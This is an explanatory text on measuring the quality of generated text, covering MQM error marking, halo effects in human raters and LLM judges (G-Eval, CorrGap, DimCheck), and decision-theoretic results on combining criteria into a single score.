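Translation researchers have taken error marking further with *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a framework that two EU projects developed between 2012 and 2018. Raters mark the words that are wrong and classify each error, and a formula then calculates the score. Freitag and colleagues adapted MQM for general translation as follows:

1. A professional translator reads the source and the translation in the context of the whole document, and highlights each error. If a segment (usually a sentence) has more than five, the translator marks the five worst.
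2. The translator gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (local conventions, such as date formats).
3. The translator also gives it a severity. Major errors are real mistakes of meaning or grammar, minor errors are smaller imperfections, and neutral errors are matters of personal taste.
4. The formula adds 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0 for a neutral one. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1. A segment too garbled for anyone to identify individual errors gets 25.
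5. The final score is the average over the translators who marked the segment. It runs from 0 (no errors) to 25.

For example, suppose the German source is "Die Bank senkte im März die Zinsen, aber viele Kunden merkten nichts davon." It means that the bank lowered interest rates in March, but many customers did not notice. The translation reads "The bank raised interest rates in March but many customers noticed nothing from it." One translator might mark it like this:

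| Marked text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "raised" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "noticed nothing from it" | Style | Minor | 1 |
| Missing comma before "but" | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

A second translator might regard the clumsy phrase as a matter of taste and give 5.1. A third might not mind the missing comma and give 6.0. The average would be 5.73. All three agree on the error that matters most, and anyone who disagrees with a score can see which words caused it.

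The total is still a weighted sum, so a translation can make up for a serious error by having few minor ones. A translation with five slightly clumsy phrases gets a penalty of 5, the same as one whose only fault is to say "raised" instead of "lowered". The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error, which would double the penalty for the wrong verb. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. These are good statistical reasons, but they are not evidence of how much a reversed meaning harms a reader. Because MQM keeps the list of errors, users with different priorities can apply other weights later without collecting new ratings.

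### How the rankings changed

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to ten translations in each of two language pairs from WMT 2020, including several by humans. In both pairs, every human translation scored better than every machine translation. From English to German, the human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 penalty points per segment, and the best machine translation averaged 2.02. WMT's own raters for this pair, who were researchers and translators, had ranked one of these human translations last of ten. For Chinese to English, WMT used crowd workers, who rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine.

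Much of the improvement probably came from the raters rather than from MQM itself. Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professional translators score the same texts on an ordinary scale from 0 to 6. This group, too, ranked every human translation above the machine systems, and its English–German ranking was almost identical to the MQM ranking. Crowd workers who used the same scale gave all ten English–German translations averages between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, crowd workers gave their highest average to a machine system that came seventh under MQM. An evaluator who only wants a ranking could get most of the benefit by hiring professionals and giving them a simple scale, though MQM also records which errors a system makes.

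Even professionals don't mark the same errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports pairwise agreement for MQM of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which is higher than for rating scales.

That 2023 paper also describes MQM as the usual gold standard when WMT tests automatic metrics. For the 2022 tests, Google paid for 11 professional translators to annotate these two language pairs.

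### Telling a halo effect from a real correlation

Criteria remain correlated when raters mark errors instead of giving scores on a scale. In the English–German data of Freitag and colleagues, the average penalties for accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.95 across the ten translations, and at about 0.75 across the seven machine translations alone. The translators who mark the errors must point to a specific fault for every penalty, so their general impression of a text has less influence than it would on a rating scale. Much of this correlation is therefore probably real, in that systems that mistranslate more also write worse German.

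A simple model shows why correlated ratings alone can't settle the question. Let f and a be a text's true fluency and accuracy, and let h be the rater's general impression, which leaks into both ratings:

F = f + h and A = a + h

If h is unrelated to f and a, the covariance of the two ratings (how far they rise and fall together) is

cov(F, A) = cov(f, a) + var(h)

The first term on the right is the real relationship between the criteria in the texts, and the second is the halo effect. If every rater scores both criteria, a study measures only the sum of the two terms.

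One remedy is to have different people score each criterion. If their impressions are independent, var(h) drops out and only the real relationship remains. In a related comparison, Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings both from the people who had marked errors and from a separate group who had not. In almost every case, errors correlated more strongly with the overall ratings of the people who had marked them. They attribute this to priming, since looking for particular errors makes raters give them more weight. Whether the cause is priming or a halo effect, collecting several scores from one person can inflate the correlations between them.

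Separate raters don't help if the same feature of a text misleads everyone. An assertive tone seems to do this, so two raters working independently may both trust the same confident falsehood. To detect this, researchers have to change one property of a text and keep the others fixed. For example, they could change a date and see whether the fluency score drops, or make the grammar clumsy without changing the facts and see whether the accuracy score drops. Either drop would be a halo effect. Small edits are safer than asking a model to rewrite the text in another tone, which can also change the facts. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the researchers needed their own error counts for comparison.

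Differences between systems can also produce misleading correlations. Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, showed this by counting the capital letters in SummEval summaries. Across systems, the count had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' coherence scores, slightly higher than the best automatic metric in the original SummEval study. Only three of the 17 systems produced capital letters, and these happened to be fairly good systems. The correlation vanished when Steen and Markert compared only summaries by the same system.

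The same comparison would be informative for pairs of criteria. If a system's more fluent summaries also tend to be its more consistent ones, differences between systems can't explain the correlation, though a halo effect still could. Experts do seem able to distinguish between summaries by the same system. Steen and Markert found that even the SummEval expert who agreed least with the other two gave such summaries coherence scores that had a rank correlation of 0.75 with theirs. However, this figure comes from the second round, after the experts had seen one another's scores.

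A weak correlation needs checking too, because random error in the ratings can make two closely related criteria look independent. In Carroll's data, the error variance for a single student's rating was 1.4 for intelligibility and 3.1 for the fidelity measure. Averaging over more raters reduces this error but not any bias the raters share.

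## Tests of language models as judges of separate criteria

Researchers can test an LLM judge for the halo effect more thoroughly than they can test people. A judge can score the same text before and after a small edit without remembering the first version, and each call costs less than a cent. These tests have found that judges' scores for different criteria overlap, that telling a judge to keep the criteria separate has little effect, and that scoring each criterion in its own call sometimes helps.

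### How a judge scores one criterion

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, described a procedure that researchers still use for comparison in 2026. It scores one criterion at a time:

1. The prompt describes the task and defines the criterion. For coherence, it explains that a summary should be well organized and build from sentence to sentence, and gives a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The prompt ends with the heading "Evaluation Steps", and the model writes its own instructions under it.
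3. The model receives the definition, these steps, the article and the summary, and fills in a form with a number.
4. The final score is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

The last step averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, because models tend to give most texts the same whole number. Suppose a model gives one summary a 2 with probability 0.1, a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.3. For another summary, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 3 in both cases, but the weighted scores are 3.2 and 2.8. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running it 20 times and counting how often it gave each number.

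On SummEval, GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the experts' scores, above the medians that Yang and colleagues found for fluency and coherence. The correlation was 0.502 without the probabilities, 0.500 without the generated steps and 0.479 without the description. So GPT-4 did nearly as well with little more than the name of the criterion.

A judge whose coherence scores correlate well with human scores may still be scoring more than coherence. The steps that the model wrote for this criterion include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval counts under relevance, so the judge's instructions themselves mixed the two criteria.

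### Changing one property of a text

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 texts, had GPT-4 write 18 versions of each with one kind of fault per version, and checked which scores fell. One text was a summary of a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet and Brian recommends other brands over Apple. In one version, several words are misspelled, and in another, Brian calls Apple the best brand. Forty annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each fault should affect.

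GPT-3.5 then scored the versions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The table shows how far its average score fell for five of them. Bold type marks the criteria that the fault should affect.

| Fault | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | **3.68** | 2.52 |
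| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

Spelling mistakes did not change the facts in a text, but they lowered its score for not contradicting the source by more than a point. Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, even though the sentences containing them were perfectly grammatical. When GPT-4 added details that the source did not mention, the hallucination score fell by 2.17 points, but the grammaticality score fell by only 0.41.

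The last two rows show the opposite failure. GPT-3.5 hardly lowered any score when sentences were missing or in the wrong order, even the score that should have fallen. Someone who looked only for unwanted score changes would find almost none in these rows and might conclude that the judge separates criteria well.

GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, detected more of the faults it should have detected than GPT-3.5 did. But grammar mistakes and conflicting facts also affected its scores for unrelated criteria more than GPT-3.5's. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically as a judge, detected the fewest of the faults it should have, and its scores for unrelated criteria were affected the most.

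Hu and colleagues also varied how they described each criterion, from the bare name to a definition with an explanation of every point on the scale. The scores hardly changed, except for criteria with unusual names such as "non-hallucination". Shorter descriptions did, however, make the scores for different criteria more alike. Grammar mistakes and contradictions still lowered scores when the prompt named no criterion. The judges therefore seem to apply a default standard of quality that a definition only partly overrides. Standardized definitions from taxonomies such as QCET may make human ratings more comparable, but they would probably change an LLM judge's scores very little.

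These models are now obsolete, but newer judges still miss changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits that either changed only the wording, so the verdict should stay the same, or made the claim go further than the evidence, so the verdict should change. Human annotators decided which kind each edit was. With the judges' thresholds set to keep at least 90% of verdicts the same after wording-only edits, 94.5% stayed the same, but the judges changed only 31.9% of the verdicts that should have changed.

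All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become firmer. For example, the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin" (the study area) becomes broader if it is changed to cover all basins, and firmer if it is changed to say that the method improves performance "substantially and consistently". The judges were about 12 percentage points more likely to catch the broader claims. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were similarly swayed by assertive text.

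### Which scores rise and fall together

Another approach is to collect many scores and see which ones vary together. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had GPT-4o compare models' answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 varied questions. The judge rated each comparison on five criteria in a single reply. They then ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgements. This method looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between the scores. A criterion's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Feuer and colleagues found three factors and named them after the criteria that loaded on them most:

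| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 93% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 87% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 37% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4% |

Correctness, completeness and style load almost equally on the first factor. A squared loading is the share of a score's variance that the factor explains, so the first factor, which correctness shares with completeness and style, explains about 65% of the variance in correctness. The second factor explains another 33%, and correctness has the highest loading on it, so the judge did distinguish correctness to some extent. The correlation between two criteria's scores is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor, which is about 0.81 for correctness and style. A weighted sum that gives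 each of these three criteria a weight of 0.2 would in effect give a weight of about 0.6 to a single general impression.

Conciseness is separate and correlates at about −0.3 with both style and completeness. This makes sense, because a short answer leaves more out and length is easy to see. Safety also looks independent, but probably only because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, which left little variation to correlate with the other criteria.

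Some of the models in the study were very weak and probably did badly on all three criteria, so the halo effect does not explain all of the shared factor. Scoring everything in one reply, along with an overall verdict, may also have made the scores more similar.

### CorrGap: testing judges on uneven texts

Planting a fault is easy for spelling, but it's hard to make a summary less relevant and change nothing else. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use texts that people have already scored instead. Suppose that a judge's relevance score partly reflects coherence. This does little harm when a summary is good or bad at both. The errors show up in summaries that are relevant but badly organized, or well organized but beside the point. CorrGap measures how much worse the judge does on such texts:

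1. Convert every human score into a percentile among all the texts. This is necessary because raw scores are not comparable. In SummEval, for instance, a score of 4.5 is below average for consistency but high for coherence.
2. For each text, calculate how far the percentile for the target criterion, pᵢ, is from the average percentile for the other criteria:

Δ = |pᵢ − mean of the other percentiles|

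3. Take all the texts with the same human score on the target criterion. Put the half with the larger values of Δ into an "uneven" group and the rest into an "even" group. Repeat this for every possible score.
4. In each group, correlate the judge's scores for the target criterion with the human scores, and take the difference:

CorrGap = |r(even) − r(uneven)|

A judge that scores the criterion independently should agree with human scores about equally well in both groups, so its CorrGap should be near 0. If a judge's scores correlate with human scores at 0.50 for even texts and 0.30 for uneven ones, its CorrGap is 0.20. The third step ensures that both groups contain the same mix of good and bad texts on the target criterion, since otherwise one group might be easier to rank.

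To check the measure, Li and Chaturvedi applied it to FActScore, which breaks a text into single facts and checks each one, in this case against the source article. Clumsy sentences or a confusing order should hardly affect such a score. On SummEval, FActScore's CorrGap for consistency was between 0.05 and 0.06 with three different models, which is not statistically significant. When the same models wrote a short analysis of each summary and then scored its consistency directly, the CorrGap was between 0.12 and 0.22 and significant for all three. Without the matching in step 3, FActScore would have failed the test with two of the models.

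Errors in the human scores could also create a gap. If scores on different criteria usually rise and fall together, raters are more likely to have misjudged a text whose score on one criterion differs from the rest, and even a perfect judge would then agree with them less in the uneven group. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed with one another about equally in both groups, so this is probably not the main cause. But their check would miss a halo effect that all the raters share.

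### Results across models and tasks

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten models on four kinds of text: the news summaries of SummEval, replies in conversations, short stories and summaries of customer reviews. They ran seven of the models with three scoring methods, including G-Eval, and the other three with only the method in which the judge writes an analysis first. Every combination of model and method had a significant CorrGap on some criteria. In every significant case, the judge did worse on the uneven texts, which is the pattern a halo effect would produce. Significant gaps were most widespread on SummEval, where 22 of the 24 combinations had them on all four criteria.

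Larger models were not reliably more independent. The table compares models from the same family. The results are averaged over the four tasks, and the judge writes an analysis before giving a score.

| Model | Correlation with human scores | CorrGap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 0.19 |
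| Qwen3 32B | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The larger Llama, Gemma or Qwen model had the higher CorrGap in four of nine comparisons across the three methods. The larger Llama agreed with people much better than the smaller one but judged the criteria slightly less independently. An evaluator who chooses a judge only by its correlation with human scores could easily miss this lack of independence.

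A low CorrGap is not enough reason to choose a judge, because a judge that does badly on all texts can't do much worse on texts whose quality is uneven across criteria. The smallest Llama had the lowest average CorrGap, 0.12, when used with a method that stages a debate between a grader and a critic, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.21. None of the ten models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so it is unclear how independently the leading models judge each criterion.

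### Telling the judge to ignore other criteria

When a judge writes out its reasoning, some of its confusion between criteria is visible. One model scoring a football summary for relevance wrote that the summary was "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow", which concerns coherence. Li and Chaturvedi's remedy, DimCheck, removes such remarks. A model reads the reasoning once for each of the other criteria and deletes any evidence that bears on that criterion but not on the one being scored. The judge then gives a new score based on the text and the shortened reasoning.

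The table compares the average CorrGap under DimCheck with that under some simpler remedies:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| Told to ignore other criteria | 0.186 | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Majority score from five runs | 0.188 | 0.168 | 0.170 |
| All criteria scored together | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.205 |
| DimCheck | 0.164 | 0.142 | 0.139 |

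Defining the other criteria and telling the judge not to let them influence the score brought no consistent improvement. It helped two of the models on short stories but made all three slightly worse on news summaries. Hu and colleagues had also found that such instructions gave only slight and unstable gains with much older models. Taking the majority of five runs did not help either, which suggests that the dependence is systematic, not random.

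DimCheck reduced the gap by 10% to 15% and left the correlation with human scores almost unchanged. It edited 56% to 84% of the judges' explanations but changed only 8% to 10% of the scores, so the explanations are probably not the main source of the halo effect. The judge still sees the whole text when it gives the new score, and a disjointed summary can lower that score even if the explanation doesn't mention the problem. DimCheck is also slow. With the Llama model, scoring SummEval took about 20 minutes and editing the explanations took another 120, although a smaller model trained for the editing cut this to about 20.

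### Is the halo effect larger than in people?

Human raters have halo effects too, so a fair test of judges needs a human comparison. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using the exam's five official criteria. Each judge scored every essay three times, giving all five scores in one reply each time. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most striking result afterwards.

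To separate the halo effect from real correlations between the criteria, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. A judge's residuals correlate if the essays it scores higher than predicted on one criterion also tend to get higher scores than predicted on the others. The judge's residual halo is the average correlation between its residuals on different criteria.

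The halo statistic averaged 0.264 across the language-model judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays and found values between 0.00 and 0.07 on the first set and 0.26 on the second. By this comparison, the judges had about as much halo as the human raters on the second set and clearly more than those on the first.

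But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays as the people, the result reversed, and the judges showed less halo than the people. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on the first set of essays, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats this later check as replacing the planned comparison but considers the question unresolved.

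Caution is justified because the human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores had not changed. This may have happened because the statistical model estimates an essay's quality from all the raters in the analysis. With eleven judges and two people, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then score it higher than predicted on every criterion, which the method counts as halo. If this is the cause, the second comparison overstates the human halo effect. The human scores for the Portuguese essays, which Sunkavalli analysed together with those of 12 judges, also had a high residual halo of 0.48.

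The audit's results on severity are clearer. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference score on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points below. Their scores had similar correlations with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53. A difference in severity hardly matters when a single judge ranks essays, but it matters for a gate, which depends on a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed with one of the stricter judges. Correcting that judge's average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed although their human scores were too low. Updating a judge can also move its scores across a threshold. The average score fell by 133 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet.

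### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once

A judge can score each criterion in a separate call, as in G-Eval, or read the whole rubric and return all the scores together. Separate calls should reduce the halo effect, because the judge doesn't see the scores it has already given. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Separate calls lowered the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not part of the original plan and needs repeating.

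Li and Chaturvedi's results are more mixed. Scoring all criteria together instead of separately clearly raised the CorrGap for Qwen, left it almost the same for Llama and slightly lowered it for Gemma. Li and Chaturvedi's judges wrote an analysis before scoring, while Sunkavalli's could not, which might explain part of the difference.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two ways of scoring with more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of texts, including chemistry answers, medical advice, essays and dialogues. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the human labels when the judge read the whole rubric and when it read one criterion at a time, and how many verdicts changed between the two.

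| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric (percentage points) | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without the learner essays | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Verdicts that differ between the two methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when the whole-rubric run is repeated (sample) | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |

On average, the choice made little difference to accuracy. For Luna and Gemini, the advantage of the whole rubric came entirely from one set of essays by learners of English. But changing the method changed many individual verdicts, more than running the judge again did. This could matter in best-of-N selection or training, where the score of a single answer counts, though it may not matter for a leaderboard that averages thousands of verdicts.

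These results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, because a judge's accuracy doesn't determine whether its errors on different criteria are independent. A judge can make the same number of errors with either method, but when it reads the whole rubric, it can make them on several criteria of the same text. The errors then add up in a weighted sum instead of partly cancelling out. The human labels may also contain a halo effect, which would make a judge with a similar halo effect appear more accurate. In one of the nine sets, the human labels for correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94, so a judge that separated the two well might appear less accurate.

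In this study, scoring each criterion in a separate call cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as scoring the whole rubric at once, so the cost rose less than the number of requests. The extra cost is probably worth paying when the scores on individual criteria matter, for example when a developer needs to know which fault to fix.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so using a different model for each criterion may not give scores as independent as those from different people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on all seven sets with graded scales, the three judges and a specialized classifier agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

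## Mathematical results on combining criteria into one score

Even if raters and judges scored every criterion without error, evaluators would still have to choose a rule for combining the scores. Mathematical results don't determine the choice, but they show what each rule assumes about the scores and the preferences of the people who use them. Evaluators can easily violate several of these assumptions without noticing.

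### Averaging ratings assumes equal steps

An average of ratings from 1 to 5 treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. Suppose two systems each write ten texts, and an editor rates the texts for accuracy. A 5 means that the editor can publish the text as it is, while a 4 means that someone still has to check it. The editor might therefore regard the last step as much larger than the others and count a 5 as 8:

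| | Ratings | Mean if a 5 counts as 5 | Mean if a 5 counts as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | Ten 4s | **4.0** | 4.0 |
| System Q | Five 5s and five 2s | 3.5 | **5.0** |

The systems swap places even though the five points are still in the same order and the editor has not changed any rating. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) distinguishes between ordinal scales, where only the order of the points has meaning, and cardinal scales, where the size of the differences does too. It treats human ratings as ordinal, which rules out averaging them. G-Eval's probability-weighted scores also assume equal steps between points, because they multiply each point's number by its probability.

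Some comparisons hold whatever numbers are assigned to the ratings, as long as their order is kept. P would do at least as well as Q on every such scale if at least as many of P's texts as Q's reached each point. Here, more of P's texts reach a 4 (ten against five), but more of Q's reach a 5 (five against none), so the ratings alone don't determine which system is better.

To justify an average, an evaluator needs to know how large the steps between scores are. One way is to ask what people would pay for each step. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (Engel and Wellman, 2014) uses willingness to pay to measure how strongly a buyer prefers one option to another. If a client would pay €10 to raise a text from 2 to 3 but €30 to raise it from 4 to 5, the second step should count three times as much.

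The geometric mean requires a scale with a meaningful zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores (5, 1) have a geometric mean of 2.24, and (2, 2) have a geometric mean of 2. If the evaluator renumbers the scale from 0 to 4, the scores become (4, 0) and (1, 1), with geometric means of 0 and 1, so the ranking reverses. Taking the minimum doesn't require equal steps between scores, but it does require a 3 for fluency to be as good as a 3 for accuracy. If raters are more lenient about fluency, the minimum will usually be the accuracy score.

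### When one criterion matters only if another is met

A weighted sum also assumes something about preferences. A group of criteria is *preferentially independent* of the others if people's choices between texts that differ only on that group stay the same, whatever scores the texts share on the other criteria. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, studied when a preference ranking can take the form of a sum:

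V = v₁(s₁) + v₂(s₂) + … + vₙ(sₙ)

Each function vᵢ converts the score on one criterion into value, and may stretch the scale unevenly. In the special case of a weighted sum, vᵢ only multiplies the score by a weight. If preferences are consistent and continuous and at least three criteria matter, a sum of such functions can represent the preferences exactly when every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest.

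The sum needs this condition because if two texts have the same accuracy score, both totals contain the same term for accuracy, which cancels out in the comparison. The level of accuracy therefore can't affect which text scores higher. The difficult part of the theorem is proving the converse, that independence is enough to guarantee a sum.

The condition fails when conciseness matters only if the answer is correct. A user might value four answers as follows:

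| | Concise | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If the score were a sum, the two columns would differ by the same amount in both rows, but here they differ by 0.2 in one row and 0 in the other. An evaluator who awards 0.2 for conciseness anyway gives credit to short wrong answers. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, giving this kind of credit for format and length led the policy away from correct answers.

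Checking each criterion separately for preferential independence is not enough, because preferences over a pair of criteria can still depend on a third. Suppose a user always prefers more accuracy, more fluency and more references. If the model is usually accurate, the user would choose a fluent answer with few references over a clumsy one with many, but if the model is unreliable, the user would choose the clumsy one in order to check it. Each criterion is preferentially independent of the other two, but fluency and references as a pair are not independent of accuracy. Engel and Wellman describe a similar case in which a buyer of hard drives treats a strong warranty as a substitute for reliability.

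According to *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016), real preferences generally satisfy independence for single criteria. Engel and Wellman note that the full condition rarely holds. They use a weaker model that adds scores for groups of criteria, which may overlap. An evaluator could score accuracy and conciseness jointly, as in the table above, and add a separate score for fluency. This requires someone to value more combinations. With five levels for each criterion, a joint table for two criteria has 25 entries, while two separate lists have 10 in total.

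Engel and Wellman simulated auctions with buyers and sellers whose preferences had this grouped structure. Auctions that used the structure usually achieved significantly more total benefit than auctions that approximated the preferences by a sum. Ignoring dependence can therefore reduce total benefit, but the simulations don't measure how often real preferences have this structure.

### Choosing between models whose answers vary

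Someone who chooses a model doesn't know which answers it will give, so they are choosing between probability distributions over profiles, which requires stronger conditions. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) illustrates this with a person who assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. In one gamble, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the expected utility is 2. In another, the person is equally likely to have both or neither, and the expected utility is 2.5.

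Both gambles give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, so a sum would rate them equally, but this person prefers the second. A sum is valid here only if preferences depend on how each criterion varies separately and not on which good scores occur together. This condition, called additive independence, fails for text if accurate answers are of little use unless they are also readable. A model that is accurate and readable half the time, and neither otherwise, is then better than one whose answers always have just one of these qualities.

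A less demanding condition is *mutual utility independence*. It requires that people's preferences between gambles on any group of criteria don't depend on the level at which the other criteria are fixed. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, summarize the consequences, which they take from a standard work by Keeney and Raiffa. If u₁ to uₙ are the utilities for the separate criteria, each scaled from 0 to 1, the overall utility u must be either a weighted sum or a product of this form:

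1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here, kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on criterion i and worst on all the others. The constant k follows from these values. With two criteria, the formula simplifies to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, the last term has a weight of 0.4, and each criterion adds more to the score when the other is high. If both are 0.7, the weight is −0.4, and each criterion partly substitutes for the other. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the score is a weighted sum. As k₁ and k₂ approach 0, the formula approaches a plain product, where conciseness adds nothing to the score of a completely wrong answer.

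Mutual utility independence reduces the number of constants. For five criteria, the product formula needs 5 constants, while a formula may need 31 if each criterion is utility independent only on its own. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives conditions that decision makers can realistically check, one for each criterion. Each condition involves only a trade-off between two criteria or a gamble on one.

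### Balanced answers that no weights can select

Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and readability. If accuracy has weight w and readability has weight 1 − w, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never has the highest sum. It ranks first under both the minimum and the geometric mean, which give it 0.45 and the other two answers 0.

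The balanced answer is on the Pareto front, but on a graph with one criterion on each axis, it lies below the straight line connecting the other two answers. A weighted sum can select only options that no such line passes above, so it never selects the balanced answer. Trying many weights therefore does not reliably find all the good compromises. An answer with scores of (0.55, 0.55) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

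A model that gives the (1, 0) answer half the time and the (0, 1) answer otherwise averages 0.5 on both criteria, which is better than 0.45. But each user receives only one of these answers, so half get an accurate answer they can't read and the other half get a readable one that is false.

Ha and Haddawy give an example of how average scores can be misleading. The value of an outcome is the product of its two scores. One plan leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Another leads to each of these with probability one quarter and to (⅓, ⅓) with probability one half. The first plan has a higher average on both scores (1/2 compared with 5/12), but its expected value is 0, while the second plan's is 1/18.

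| | Only extremes | Half balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the first criterion | **0.50** | 0.42 |
| Average on the second criterion | **0.50** | 0.42 |
| Average value of an outcome | 0 | **0.06** |

The plan with only extreme outcomes has the higher average score on both criteria but is worthless overall. Ha and Haddawy prove that this can't happen if the value is a weighted sum, or if the scores on different criteria vary independently of each other. Otherwise, it matters whether an evaluator first averages each criterion across answers or first combines the criteria for each answer. A leaderboard that takes the minimum of a model's average scores would give the extreme plan 0.5, while one that averages the minimum score of each answer would give it 0. In training, the reward usually applies to single answers, so a minimum would discourage a mixture of extreme answers, while an equally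 weighted sum would reward it more than the balanced answer.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

An evaluator who doubts that scores on different criteria are comparable could keep only the rankings. Each criterion then acts as a voter that ranks the models, and the rule for combining them is a voting system. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least two voters and three options, no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

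- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks A above B, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether A ranks above B depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides.

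Arrow's non-dictatorship condition is less compelling for criteria than for people, because letting one criterion override the others treats nobody unfairly. For example, an evaluator of medical answers might rank models by accuracy and use other criteria only to break ties, which makes accuracy a dictator in Arrow's sense.

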